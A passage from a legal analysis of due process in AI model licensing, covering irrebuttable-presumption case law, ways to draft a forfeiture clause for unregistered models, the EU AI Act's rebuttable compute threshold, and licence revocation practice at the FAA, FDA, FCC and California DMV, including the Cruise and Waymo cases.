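Two weeks later, in *U.S. Department of Agriculture v. Murry*, the U.S. Supreme Court applied the same reasoning to food stamps. Congress wanted to stop the student children of wealthy parents from getting food stamps, so it excluded any household if someone who lived elsewhere and was not poor enough for food stamps had claimed one of its adult members as a tax dependant. One woman, who lived with two sons and ten grandchildren on an income of $57.50 a month, lost her food stamps because her former husband had claimed the sons and a grandchild on his tax return. The Court found that his tax return did not show whether her household could afford food.

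In *Cleveland Board of Education v. LaFleur* (1974), the Court rejected rules that forced pregnant teachers to take unpaid leave four or five months before the birth. The rules applied even if a teacher's doctor was certain that she was fit to teach.

These cases would help Larch a great deal if they were the Court's most recent rulings on the issue. The hypothetical clause makes safety the reason for the forfeiture, but an unregistered model isn't necessarily unsafe, and officials could test whether it is.

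### Does every rule presume something?

Critics objected that the same reasoning would invalidate almost any law. Karst (1986) explains in *Irrebuttable Presumption* that a ban on driving under 16 can be described as a conclusive presumption that all younger people drive badly, which isn't universally true. Chief Justice Burger, dissenting in *Vlandis*, gave the example of a state that licenses only doctors who graduated from an accredited school, so a brilliant self-taught doctor never gets a chance to prove her skill. Justice Holmes had made the underlying point decades earlier, that a conclusive presumption is a rule of law in another form.

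A compute threshold shows why the objection is strong. One could say that a law with a threshold of 10^26 operations presumes that every model above it needs watching. If Larch could demand a hearing on whether its model needed watching, every other developer could too, and the threshold would no longer save anyone work.

Justice Marshall wrote in *Murry* that government must treat people in similar situations alike, and that it sometimes needs a hearing to discover whose situations are similar. In his view, if the private interest is very important and a hearing would be easy to arrange, a general rule should only shift the burden of proof. In other cases, belonging to the category is enough for the rule to apply. *The Conclusive Presumption Doctrine* (1974), a note in the Michigan Law Review, similarly describes the doctrine as requiring individual decisions wherever they are feasible.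 However, it favors judging such laws under equal protection.

Marshall's reply explains why a father gets a hearing about losing his children and a 15-year-old doesn't get one about driving. But it leaves judges to decide which interests are important enough, and Karst saw the doctrine as strict review of a law's substance in disguise. That may be justified for family life, but the critics have the better argument when it comes to regulating companies, because legislatures need to be able to draw simple lines and judges have no obvious basis for choosing which ones to reopen.

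### How the Court drew back

The U.S. Supreme Court largely accepted the critics' argument in *Weinberger v. Salfi* (1975). A man died of a heart attack less than six months after his wedding, and his widow applied for Social Security benefits. The law required a marriage of at least nine months, to deter people from marrying the dying for their benefits. The widow failed this requirement whether or not her marriage was a sham.

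The Court upheld the rule. It distinguished *Vlandis* because Connecticut had claimed to care about genuine residence but excluded evidence of it, whereas the Social Security Act set an objective condition. It warned that extending the earlier cases would turn them into "a virtual engine of destruction" for ordinary legislation, including the 60-day deadline for bringing a lawsuit like this one. The Court asked only whether Congress could rationally have concluded that a fixed rule would prevent abuse and that individual inquiries would cost too much.

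A year later, in *Usery v. Turner Elkhorn Mining Co.*, the U.S. Supreme Court considered a presumption that the law explicitly made irrebuttable. If an X-ray or other clinical evidence showed that a coal miner had the final stage of black lung disease, the law treated him as totally disabled, and his employer had to pay. Mine operators wanted to prove that some of these miners could still work. The Court replied that Congress could have ordered payment to everyone with the disease, so writing the rule as a presumption did not make it unconstitutional.

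The Court never overruled *Vlandis*, however. A few months after *Salfi*, it relied on the doctrine again to reject a Utah rule that denied unemployment benefits to women late in pregnancy. The Seventh Circuit's *Miller v. Carter* (1977) shows how unsure this left the lower courts. Miller had served seven years for armed robbery and completed his parole. Chicago refused him a taxi driver's licence because a city ordinance imposed a lifetime ban on anyone convicted of a crime involving a deadly weapon. The judges declined to apply the irrebuttable presumption doctrine, which they called a thicket. They ruled for him on equal protection instead, because a driver who already held a licence and then committed the same crime could ask the mayor to let him keep it.

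An AI law could easily contain the same flaw. If it automatically shut out a new company that missed the registration date but let established licence holders explain the same lapse, the new company would have a good argument under *Miller*.

### The mining claims in *Locke*

The closest precedent for the hypothetical clause is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Locke* (1985). Americans had been able to claim minerals on federal land with little paperwork since the nineteenth century, and by 1975 there were more than 6 million claims outside the national forests. Many had been dormant for decades, and the government had no central list of claims. Congress therefore required owners to record their claims with the Bureau of Land Management within three years and to file a short notice every year afterwards, "prior to December 31". Failure to file would "be deemed conclusively to constitute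 an abandonment" of the claim.

The Lockes and their partners owned ten gravel claims near Ely, Nevada, worth several million dollars. They had worked the claims for about 20 years and earned more than $1 million from them in the latest year. They recorded the claims on time in 1979. The Lockes' daughter then asked the local office of the Bureau of Land Management when the first annual notice was due, and by her account staff told her to file on or before 31 December. A 1978 Bureau pamphlet gave the same date. The family delivered the notice by hand on 31 December 1980. The following April, the Bureau wrote to say the claims were void because the last day to file had been 30 December.

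Most owners in this position could have staked the same claim again, but the Lockes couldn't because a 1955 law had closed federal land to new claims for common materials such as gravel. They sued and won in the trial court, which held that the filing statute irrebuttably presumed that late filers meant to give up their claims. The Lockes had delivered their papers by hand on New Year's Eve, which plainly showed that they meant to keep their claims, so they would have had a strong case under *Vlandis*.

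The Supreme Court reversed, six to three, in an opinion by Justice Marshall, who had defended individual hearings in *Murry*. Mining law traditionally distinguished abandonment, which depends on the owner's intention, from forfeiture, which requires only a failure to obey the law. Marshall concluded that Congress had written "abandonment" but meant forfeiture. The Lockes' intentions were therefore irrelevant and the statute presumed nothing about them, so a hearing of the kind *Vlandis* required would have had nothing to decide.

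He also rejected the argument that filing one day late was close enough. If one day were acceptable, ten days might be too, and some owners would always narrowly miss any deadline.

Marshall also held that automatic forfeiture was constitutional. He reasoned that a legislature may make people perform reasonable duties to keep their property, and that filing one paper a year was a very small burden. The government owed no compensation, because the owners could easily have avoided the loss. It also did not have to warn each owner individually, because Congress had published the law and given people three years to learn about it, and every owner who faced the annual deadline had already filed once. The Bureau did allow an appeal on whether an owner had filed, and the Lockes had used it.

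Justice Powell dissented because he thought a deadline one day before the end of the year was too confusing to give fair notice. Justice O'Connor joined the majority but found the result troubling. She suggested that estoppel might bar the government from enforcing the deadline because its own staff had given the wrong date. The Court left that question for the trial court. Larch shouldn't rely on estoppel if an official misinforms it, because in 1990 the Court noted that it had reversed every finding of estoppel against the government that it had reviewed.

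Courts have continued to follow *Locke* in cases about small omissions. The D.C. Circuit (2003) cited *Locke* in upholding the forfeiture of mining claims whose owner had missed a deadline to apply for a waiver and hadn't paid a fee of $100 per claim.

### How far *Locke* reaches

The government owned the land under the Lockes' claims, and Marshall said this gave Congress especially broad power over those claims. A developer could therefore argue that *Locke* has little to do with a model that a private company trained on its own chips.

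*Texaco v. Short* (1982) weakens that argument. Under an Indiana law, private rights to coal, oil and gas lapsed and passed to the surface owner if nobody had used them for 20 years and the holder hadn't filed a claim. Holders had two years after the law took effect to file. Several who lost their rights complained that nobody had warned them. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law by five votes to four, holding that property owners are expected to know the laws that affect their property.

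But the rights in *Texaco*, which were on private land, had lain unused for two decades, whereas Larch's model would be earning money or about to. *Locke* did involve a working business, but it was on public land. The Supreme Court hasn't decided whether a legislature can take a private company's main product, while the company is operating, because the company failed to file a form. The general reasoning in both opinions favours the legislature, but a judge could distinguish both cases.

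Both decisions also depended on the owner's ability to avoid the loss. A developer that finished a training run before the law existed couldn't have registered it in advance. An AI law should therefore give developers time to register existing models and apply any forfeiture only to developers that miss the deadline.

### Facts that the law makes irrelevant

The U.S. Supreme Court stated the principle behind *Locke* more generally in *Connecticut Department of Public Safety v. Doe* (2003). Connecticut published the names, addresses and photographs of convicted sex offenders on a website. One of them wanted a hearing to prove he wasn't currently dangerous. The Court held that he had no right to one, because the law applied to everyone with a conviction, dangerous or not. He had already been able to contest his conviction at trial.

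Officials stated on the website that they had not assessed whether anyone listed was dangerous. That statement helped the state because it confirmed that dangerousness was irrelevant to the list. An AI regulator could publish a similar notice beside a list of unregistered models. If the regulator instead called the models "unsafe", a developer could demand a chance to answer the accusation.

The Court in *Doe* said only that a hearing is pointless when the fact at issue doesn't matter under the statute. A developer could still argue that the rule itself is unconstitutional, for example because it is irrational or restricts speech. Justice Souter added that equal protection claims remained available, since Connecticut let some offenders, but not others, ask a court for an exemption.

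### Three ways to write the clause

The hypothetical "danger clause" is the easiest to attack. If the rest of the licensing law allows officials to revoke a licence only when a model is unsafe, the law itself makes safety the test, and *Bell* and *Vlandis* suggest that Larch must have a chance to present its evidence. The government would cite *Turner Elkhorn* to argue that Congress could have banned unregistered models directly, and *Locke* to argue that a court should read the clause as a forfeiture. It would probably win in federal court. But it would gain nothing from using the word "unsafe", which makes a lawsuit more likely and also gives Larch a claim based on official stigma.

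A penalty clause would leave safety out:

> If a developer does not register a run before it begins, it forfeits the right to deploy the resulting model.

By 1996, the mining rules had adopted wording of this kind. They provided that a missed filing would "constitute a forfeiture" and did not mention abandonment (Code of Federal Regulations, 1996). Unless releasing a model counts as speech, a court would apply rational basis review, under which a rule stands if the legislature could reasonably have thought that it served a legitimate purpose. The penalty clause should pass because it would give developers a strong reason to register and let officials tell whether a model was lawful by looking at a list.

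Larch could still contest the facts that trigger the penalty. *Texaco* distinguishes a rule that takes effect automatically from a later judgment that it has taken effect in a particular case. The Indiana law could end mineral rights without warning, but the owner was entitled to notice and a hearing before a court ruled that those particular rights had lapsed.

For a training run, that hearing might be complicated. If Larch's chips average 40% of their peak speed over the 30 days, the run totals 1.04 × 10^26 operations and crosses the threshold. If they average 38%, it totals 9.8 × 10^25 and doesn't. Whether Larch lost the model would depend on Larch's logs, so it would need to see the agency's calculation and be able to challenge it. Larch could also argue that its form arrived on time, that an exemption applied or that another company carried out the run. The penalty clause therefore avoids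 a hearing on safety, but Larch would still need one on whether the clause applies.

A rebuttable clause would keep the presumption of danger but let the developer answer it:

> The law presumes that an unregistered model is unsafe unless its developer shows that it meets the standards for registered models.

*Turner Elkhorn* upheld several rebuttable presumptions of this kind. For instance, if a miner with black lung disease had worked in coal mines for at least ten years, the law presumed that his work had caused it unless the employer showed otherwise. The Court required only "some rational connection" between the fact proved and the fact presumed. A developer that hides a run has avoided official attention, so it is reasonable to connect hiding with danger. The connection is much weaker when a form arrives a day late, but Larch could rebut the presumption at the hearing. The balancing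 test from *Mathews* would determine how full the hearing had to be.

| Version | Likely review in federal court | What Larch can contest |
|---|---|---|
| Danger clause | *Vlandis* if safety is the law's own test; otherwise rational basis | The size of the run, the filing and any exemption; safety only if *Vlandis* applies |
| Penalty clause | Rational basis, with fair warning | The size of the run, the filing and any exemption |
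| Rebuttable clause | A rational connection between not registering and danger | The same facts, and whether the model is safe |

The rebuttable clause is the best of the three. The penalty clause may be constitutional, but it would treat a clerical error the same as a hidden training run and could keep people from using a safe model. A fine can punish the late filing, so the hearing can focus on whether the model is dangerous. Congress should also state whether the clause overrides section 558(c), which gives federal licence holders a chance to comply.

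### Fair warning

A legislature can usually give enough warning by publishing a law and allowing time to comply. The main exception comes from *Lambert v. California* (1957). Los Angeles required anyone with a felony conviction who stayed in the city for more than five days to register with the police. Virginia Lambert didn't register, and a court convicted her without proof that she knew she had to. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction because simply living in a city would not prompt a person to ask whether she had to register.

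*Lambert* would be of little help to Larch, because a company about to spend $144 million on a training run can be expected to ask a lawyer. Larch would have a better argument if the law didn't say whether repeated calculations count towards the threshold, because it might then have had no fair warning that its run exceeded the threshold. A legislature should therefore define precisely how calculations are counted before it makes forfeiture depend on a threshold.

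The time allowed to comply also matters, and owners had three years in *Locke* and two in *Texaco*. New York's registration portal opened 52 days before the duty to file took effect. That is probably enough time for a few large companies to file a short form, especially when they had known about the law since March and the penalty is $1,000 a day. A 52-day window would be harder to defend if a company that missed it could lose the right to deploy its model.

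### Is forfeiture an excessive fine?

The Eighth Amendment forbids excessive fines, and since *Timbs v. Indiana* (2019) the Supreme Court has applied this rule to the states as well as the federal government. Its most relevant decision is *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998). Hosep Bajakajian tried to leave the country with $357,144 in cash without reporting it. The money was lawfully his, and he could have taken it abroad if he had reported it. The government sought to forfeit all of it. The Court held that full forfeiture would be grossly disproportionate to a reporting offence for which the sentencing guidelines set a maximum fine of $5,000.

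The government sought about 71 times the maximum fine from Bajakajian. New York's fine for filing a week late is $7,000, but if Larch had Anthropic's revenue, a year without its models would cost it about $68 billion, or nearly 10 million times as much.

Larch would have to overcome two difficulties before a court compared the numbers. The first is that losing the right to deploy may not count as a fine, which the Supreme Court has described as a payment to the government, in money or property, as punishment for an offence. The Eighth Amendment might well apply if officials seized the model's weights or the income from it, but if they only forbade Larch to sell access, the government would receive nothing. In *Hudson v. United States* (1997), a case about double punishment, the Court also observed that officials had not traditionally regarded the loss of a voluntarily granted privilege as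 punishment. The second difficulty is that the Court has never decided whether the ban on excessive fines protects companies.

### Stricter state courts

State courts can find more protection in their own constitutions than the US Supreme Court finds in the federal one. Pennsylvania still uses the irrebuttable presumption doctrine, and *Where Presumption Overshoots* discusses the leading case, *Department of Transportation v. Clayton* (1996). The state had recalled a man's driving licence for a year after he had a seizure, under a rule that allowed no exception even if his doctor said he could drive safely. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court struck down the rule because the state's concern was whether he was competent to drive, which medical evidence could show. In 2014 the same court used the doctrine against lifetime registration for juvenile sex offenders.

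If Pennsylvania adopted the danger clause, Larch's test results would serve the same role as the doctor's evidence in *Clayton*. The state could reply that AI tests are less reliable than a neurologist's opinion, so it had no reasonable alternative to the presumption. But its reliance on the same tests to clear registered models would weaken that reply. The penalty clause would be safer in Pennsylvania too, since its purpose would be to make developers file.

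Virginia's highest court went further in a 1981 workers' compensation case about firefighters, holding that a presumption must be rebuttable to satisfy due process. Duane's *The Constitutionality of Irrebuttable Presumptions* (2006) argues that this can't be right, because dozens of Virginia statutes contain conclusive presumptions and the court itself conclusively presumes that a child under seven can't be guilty of contributory negligence. Duane's criticism is convincing, but a developer sued in Virginia would still cite the rule. The state could avoid the problem by not using the word "presumed".

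### The European Union's rebuttable threshold

The EU's AI Act uses a compute threshold as a presumption that developers can contest. When Larch notifies the European Commission that its model is above the threshold, it can argue that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. For example, it might show that the training run went badly and that the model performs worse than older models below the threshold.

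Larch has to supply the evidence. If the Commission finds Larch's arguments insufficient, the model counts as one with systemic risk. If the Commission designates a model on its own initiative, the provider can ask it to reconsider, but only after six months and only with objective, detailed and new reasons. If the Commission refuses, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

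Six months is a long time for a product that may soon be out of date, but Larch can keep selling the model while it waits. If its argument fails, Larch only has to meet the extra duties that apply to such models, and the Act doesn't make a provider forfeit a model for a late notice. Because the stakes are lower, it is reasonable to put the burden on the company that knows most about the model.

### Presumptions that are rebuttable only in name

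A right to rebut a presumption is worth little if nobody can use it. *Effectively Irrebuttable Presumptions* (Lieu, 2024) examines a 2002 American immigration rule under which officials presume that certain drug-trafficking convictions are "particularly serious", which stops a person from getting protection against return to a country where they face persecution. The person can rebut the presumption only by meeting at least six criteria, including a very small amount of drugs and a minor role in the crime. Officials consider threats or coercion only if the person has met all six.

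Lieu describes a Venezuelan man she calls Henry Sanchez. A drug cartel threatened to torture or kill his wife and child unless he carried heroin to the United States. He swallowed balloons of it, which burst and put him in a coma. Because he had carried the drugs himself, he couldn't claim a minor role, and the immigration judge never considered the threats. In two decades of publicly available decisions, Lieu found only one person who had overcome the presumption, though courts had accepted the government's description of it as rebuttable.

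She proposes four signs that a presumption has become irrebuttable in practice. Officials may skip the question of rebuttal, the rule's structure may exclude the relevant evidence, the standard of proof may be unreasonably high, or almost nobody may succeed in rebutting the presumption. A low success rate is weaker evidence than the other signs, since a well-designed presumption might be correct nearly every time, but it is a good reason to look for the others.

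An AI law could fail in the same way. If Larch had to prove that its unregistered model could never contribute to a catastrophe, it would always lose, because no existing test can prove that. It would also always lose if officials relied on a classified benchmark and refused to tell Larch what it measured. The rebuttable clause deals with the first problem by requiring Larch to meet the standards that registered models meet. The agency should also let Larch take the tests promptly. It should publish its reasons in each case along with the number of developers that succeed, because so few companies train frontier models that little could be learned from the numbers alone for years.

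## How does enforcement differ across sectors?

No court has reviewed the revocation of a licence for an AI model, but American regulators have long taken permission away from airlines, drug companies, nuclear plants, banks and telephone carriers. Their procedures vary widely. An airline grounded in an emergency can get an independent ruling in about a week on whether the emergency is real, while the owners of a closed bank have to sue to get it back.

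### The procedures compared

The first six rows of the table are based on federal statutes and how agencies apply them. The last row is based mainly on rules that the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted in April 2026.

| Sector | Trigger | Prior notice | Emergency power | Time to a hearing | Who decides | Route to court |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Air safety and the public interest require it | Charges and a chance to answer | Order takes effect at once | Ruling on the emergency within 5 days of a request; on the whole appeal within 60 days | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), then a separate safety board | Federal appeals court; pilots can choose a trial court |
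| Medicines | New evidence on safety or effectiveness, or a false application | Notice and a chance for a hearing | Health secretary can suspend approval for an imminent hazard | "Expedited" after a suspension, with no fixed limit | Food and Drug Administration (FDA); the secretary in an emergency | Federal appeals court |
| Medical devices | Similar; for a stop order, a reasonable probability of serious harm or death | Notice and an informal hearing before approval ends | FDA can order a company to stop distribution at once | Within 10 days of a stop order | FDA | Federal appeals court for a withdrawn approval |
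| Nuclear power | False statement, breach, or facts that would have justified refusal | Written notice and a chance to comply | Order takes effect at once | On request, with no fixed limit in the statute | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Federal appeals court |
| National banks | Unsafe practices; insolvency | Charges and a hearing before loss of deposit insurance | Regulator can close a failing bank without notice | None before closure | Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation; Comptroller of the Currency for closure | Appeals court for insurance; trial court for closure, within 30 days |
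| Telephone and data lines | Public interest, including national security | None specified by statute; written exchanges in practice | None specified | No fixed limit | Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Federal appeals court |
| Driverless cars in California | Listed breaches, or an unreasonable risk | 30 days | Immediate order for an imminent hazard, a safety misrepresentation or other listed grounds | Before an ordinary order takes effect; within 21 days of a request after an immediate one | DMV director or a DMV official | State trial court |

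In aviation, the FAA issues orders against certificate holders, and a separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, hears their appeals. Under section 44709 of Title 49 of the U.S. Code, the certificate normally stays in force during the appeal. In an emergency the order takes effect immediately, but the holder has 48 hours to ask the Board to review whether an emergency exists. If the Board finds that none does, it puts the order on hold.

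The same section covers type certificates, the FAA's approvals of aircraft designs, but the agency can ground a fleet without revoking its certificate. The FAA banned Boeing 737 MAX flights on 13 March 2019, three days after the second of two crashes that killed 346 people in total. Boeing kept its type certificate, and the FAA lifted the ban 20 months later, after Boeing had changed the flight-control software.

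Drug makers usually keep selling a drug until the FDA has heard their case. Only the health secretary, acting personally, can suspend an approval before then. A secretary did this in 1977 for phenformin, a diabetes drug that could cause a fatal build-up of acid in the blood. Doctors still had about 90 days to move patients to other treatments, because suddenly stopping a diabetic's medicine is also dangerous.

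Nuclear plant owners get notice and a chance to comply unless safety or a wilful breach justifies an immediate order. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The reactors had no known mechanical fault, but the plant stayed closed for two years while its owner replaced managers and retrained staff.

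Banks are unusual because advance notice of a hearing can itself cause harm. If a regulator announced a hearing on whether a bank was insolvent, depositors would withdraw their money before it began. The Supreme Court accepted this as a reason for seizing an institution without a prior hearing in *Fahey v. Mallonee* (1947), which concerned a savings association. Customers are much better protected than owners. When California closed Silicon Valley Bank on a Friday in March 2023, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation set up a temporary bank that gave depositors access to all their money on Monday.

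### China Telecom's revocation on paper

China Telecom (Americas) is the American subsidiary of a Chinese state-owned company. It carried calls and data with the FCC's permission, which section 214 of the Communications Act requires. Its permission for international lines depended on a 2007 letter to the Justice Department and other agencies, in which it promised to take "all practicable measures" to prevent unauthorised access to American records. It also promised to tell those agencies about any application it made to the FCC.

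In April 2020 federal agencies recommended that the FCC revoke China Telecom Americas' authorisations. The FCC asked the company why it should not start proceedings, and the company replied with a 72-page brief and 15 exhibits. The FCC started proceedings that December and invited public comments and a further reply, which ran to 62 pages. It revoked the authorisations in November 2021, about 19 months after the recommendation. The Benton Institute's *FCC Revokes China Telecom America's Telecommunications Services Authority* reports that the company had sixty days to end its services.

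The FCC's security case against China Telecom rested on the Chinese government's control of the company and on the company's technical abilities. China Telecom didn't dispute that the Chinese government ultimately owned it, that Chinese law required it to cooperate with state cybersecurity inspections, or that it could reroute American traffic through China. It called the danger speculative, and the hacking prosecutions cited against it involved other Chinese defendants. The D.C. Circuit replied in *China Telecom (Americas) Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission* (2022) that the FCC didn't have to wait for the risk to materialise.

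The FCC also found that China Telecom had broken its promises. The company admitted in 2016 that it had stored some American records abroad in 2013 and 2014. In 2021 its foreign affiliates could still access such records through a shared database. It had failed to tell the agencies about two FCC applications. The court held that these breaches alone justified revocation.

China Telecom wanted access to the government's evidence, a live hearing before a neutral judge and a chance to come into compliance. The court ruled that it was entitled to none of these. The FCC's rules provide for trial-type hearings before it revokes a radio station's licence, but they don't cover section 214 authorisations. The *Mathews* balancing test didn't require a live hearing because the parties disagreed about what the facts meant, and no witness's honesty was in question.

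The company also relied on section 558(c) of the Administrative Procedure Act, which gives licence holders a chance to comply. The court doubted that such a chance would have helped, since the FCC had asked whether anything short of revocation would solve the problem and the company couldn't change its owner.

The judges based their decision only on unclassified evidence. They also privately checked the classified file for anything that helped the company, and found nothing. That check was useful, but a weak substitute for letting a security-cleared lawyer read the file, because judges may overlook a technical detail that an engineer would find important.

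The D.C. Circuit rejected a similar claim of inadequate procedure in *Pacific Networks Corp. v. FCC* (2023). The Ninth Circuit upheld another revocation, over one dissent, in *China Unicom (Americas) Ops. v. FCC* (2024). Judges Henderson and Katsas, who disagreed about Anthropic in September 2026, both joined the unanimous *China Telecom* decision.

The government could cite these rulings to argue that it doesn't have to wait for a model to cause harm. They would be less useful against Larch in the dispute over its biology test. Larch and the laboratory disagree about whether a test without filters is evidence about the product, so cross-examining the laboratory's staff might change the result. Larch can also repair a filter, whereas China Telecom couldn't replace the Chinese state as its owner.

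### Cruise in 2023

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, lost its permission much faster. In August 2023 its cars blocked emergency responders and collided with a fire engine. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), at the time the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit. It considered either step too drastic, so it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet voluntarily.

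On the evening of 2 October, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked hard, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour.

The California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) says that the day after the crash, Cruise showed officials a video that ended at the car's first stop, and that nobody from the company mentioned that the car had then dragged the pedestrian. The DMV learned of the dragging from another agency, asked for the full video and received it on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permission to carry passengers without a driver, with immediate effect, on the grounds that the cars weren't safe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

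In January 2024, a law firm hired by Cruise gave a somewhat different account. It reported that staff had meant to show regulators the whole video but that a poor internet connection had probably interfered. A hearing could have settled what the DMV saw. On either account, Cruise's staff didn't point out the dragging, which was the most important fact.

The DMV had a strong safety reason to act without notice, since every Cruise car could have made the same mistake. But it issued the order 11 days after it received the full video. That was long enough to ask Cruise for a written answer, and the order doesn't mention such a request.

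Cruise had five days to request a hearing, which the California DMV would have had to provide within 21 days of the request, and the suspension would have stayed in force in the meantime. According to the *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023), the DMV also suspended driverless testing but let Cruise keep testing with a safety driver. KQED's *California DMV Pumps the Brakes on Cruise Driverless Taxis in San Francisco* reported that the state's utilities commission then suspended Cruise's separate permit to carry the public.

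The suspension of Cruise's driverless permits had no end date. Cruise could apply for reinstatement after showing that it had corrected the problems, but it never regained the permits, and General Motors eventually stopped funding the service. A temporary order can therefore end a business, just as a revocation can, if the company runs out of money or gives up before it is reinstated.

### Waymo in 2026

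The April 2026 rules let the DMV restrict a company more precisely, by reducing its fleet, hours or operating area, or by requiring a person in the car. On 11 November it used this kind of power to bar Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, from running driverless cars on California's freeways.

The evidence came from two incidents. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reports that on 5 November three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280.

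Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May after its cars entered construction zones, and the federal recall it filed in June described more than a dozen such incidents. It began restoring the rides on 29 July, starting in Phoenix (Engadget, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, 2026). A DMV spokesman told KQED that the November incidents followed earlier restrictions and repairs, and that construction workers were present in the zones (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026).

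Waymo replied that nobody had been hurt on Route 101 and that these were largely isolated incidents. It says its cars are involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. That figure is a good argument against taking the cars off every road, because some passengers would switch to more dangerous human drivers. It is a weaker argument against barring them from construction zones, where an error could kill a worker on foot and where Waymo's first repair had apparently failed.

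The order is much narrower than the one against Cruise. It covers both Waymo's deployment and its driverless-testing permits, but only on freeways, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo can still carry passengers on city streets and test on freeways with a specialist behind the wheel. A ban on entering known closures would have been even narrower, but it would have relied on the cars to recognise closures, and their ability to do that was in doubt.

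Waymo also chose to stop freeway rides in its other markets, although California had no power to require this. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists five areas with freeway service, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

To get the restriction lifted, Waymo must show that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The rules require the DMV to lift a restriction once it is satisfied that the company has corrected the deficiencies, but they set no deadline for that decision. Waymo could also ask within five days for a hearing, which would be held within 21 days of the request, but the restriction would stay in force in the meantime.

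That hearing has two weaknesses. The DMV's director or a member of the department's staff presides, so the company doesn't reach an independent decision-maker until it goes to court. And after an immediate suspension, the company must show why the suspension should end. The rules don't assign the burden of proof when the order is only a restriction. California should put that burden on the DMV, which had the evidence when it acted.

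### Losing permission for one use

Waymo lost its permission for one kind of road and kept the rest of its business. An AI product in a regulated sector can similarly lose permission for one use. Suppose a company called Alder builds a product on Larch's model that looks for tumours in X-rays, and Larch sells the same model to law firms and schools. Alder needs the FDA's permission because it intends its product to diagnose disease, but Larch doesn't need it to sell a general assistant.

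If the X-ray reader begins to miss tumours and this could cause serious harm, the FDA can order Alder to stop distributing it and must offer the company an informal hearing within 10 days. The order doesn't affect Larch's other customers. A hospital that has to stop using the X-ray reader can still use Larch's model to draft letters.

The FDA can withdraw approval for one use of a drug while leaving its other uses approved. In 2008 it approved Avastin for advanced breast cancer based on early evidence. Later trials didn't show that the drug helped those patients live longer, and the side effects were serious. After a two-day hearing in 2011, the FDA withdrew approval for that use, but Avastin stayed on sale for other cancers, and doctors could still prescribe it for breast cancer on their own judgement.

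The same gap would exist for AI. A radiologist could upload an X-ray to Larch's general assistant and ask about tumours. The FDA could treat the model as a medical device if Larch promoted it for that purpose, but the agency has much less control over how doctors use a general tool. Larch could close part of the gap by having the model refuse to diagnose scans.

Alder would also have some protection if the FDA changed its mind. Most AI medical devices reach the market through clearance, which is lighter than full approval and requires a company to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The FDA cleared a knee implant called Menaflex in 2008, then decided it had made a mistake and withdrew the clearance. In *Ivy Sports Medicine v. Burwell* (2014), the D.C. Circuit held that the agency should have followed the statute's procedure for reclassifying devices, which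 included public notice and comment.

Alder is much more exposed to action against Larch. If the government took the underlying model off the market, the X-ray reader would stop working, even if the FDA had found nothing wrong with the reader. As a customer, Alder would probably have no constitutional right to a hearing. An order against Larch could avoid this shutdown by exempting uses that another regulator has already approved, unless those uses are part of the danger.

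### What explains the differences?

How quickly harm can occur explains some of the differences in the table. A faulty aircraft can crash on its next flight, so the FAA can act before a hearing, whereas the harm from a medicine often shows up only in statistics gathered over months. But the FCC spent 19 months on the China Telecom case even though it described the company as a serious security threat. It had time to do so partly because the danger came from the company's lasting relationship with the Chinese state, not from a fault that could cause an accident at any moment.

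Bank owners get no hearing before regulators close their bank, even though they rarely recover it and one might expect more process before a loss that is hard to reverse. Regulators skip the hearing because the danger of a bank run outweighs the danger of a mistaken closure. This reason doesn't apply to most AI cases. A private warning to Larch wouldn't make its customers withdraw anything, though criminals might learn from a public warning that a weakness exists.

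The number of licensees affects how much a regulator can standardise. The FAA oversees hundreds of thousands of pilots, which generates enough cases to support a separate board with its own judges and short deadlines. By June 2026, California had issued driverless deployment permits to only three companies. An agency with so few cases can tailor its orders to each company, as the DMV did with Waymo, but it has few precedents to keep its decisions consistent and may become too close to each company's executives.

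How much customers rely on a product mainly affects what happens after the decision. Diabetics had 90 days to change medicines, China Telecom's customers had 60 days to find another carrier, and bank depositors got a replacement bank over a weekend. Robotaxi passengers needed no such help because they could call another car. A general-purpose model has customers in all these positions, so an order that treats them all alike will be too harsh for some or too slow for others.

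Secrecy seems to affect how fair the rules are in practice more than it affects the formal rules themselves. The FCC had classified evidence against China Telecom but could defend its decision without using it. Aviation and nuclear regulators also handle secrets, yet a pilot accused of flying unsafely can usually see the evidence. If a regulator's only evidence against Larch were a classified test, Larch would receive less due process than most companies in the table.

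### What carries over to general-purpose models?

The aviation board's five-day ruling is the feature most worth copying. The FAA can act at once, but people who didn't issue the order quickly review its claim of an emergency. AI would produce too few cases to keep a new board busy, so Congress could borrow administrative law judges from another agency and give them technical advisers. The judges would need to be able to put the order on hold, as the aviation board can.

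California's graduated restrictions also carry over well to AI, as long as the developer controls access to the model. An official could limit Larch's biology answers or its ability to run code, much as the DMV limited Waymo to city streets, but no comparable restriction works once a model's weights are published.

Type certification is a poor fit for frontier AI because a developer may replace its model within months. The FAA approves a specific design, and the manufacturer must get significant changes to it approved. Boeing has developed the 737 under a type certificate from 1967, amending it for each new version. The FDA aims to complete a standard review of a new drug in ten months. If Larch replaced its model every six months, approval after a review that long would come when Larch had already retired the model. Mark and Scher propose the FAA, the FDA and the nuclear regulator as examples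 for AI, but warn of this mismatch between official timetables and AI progress.

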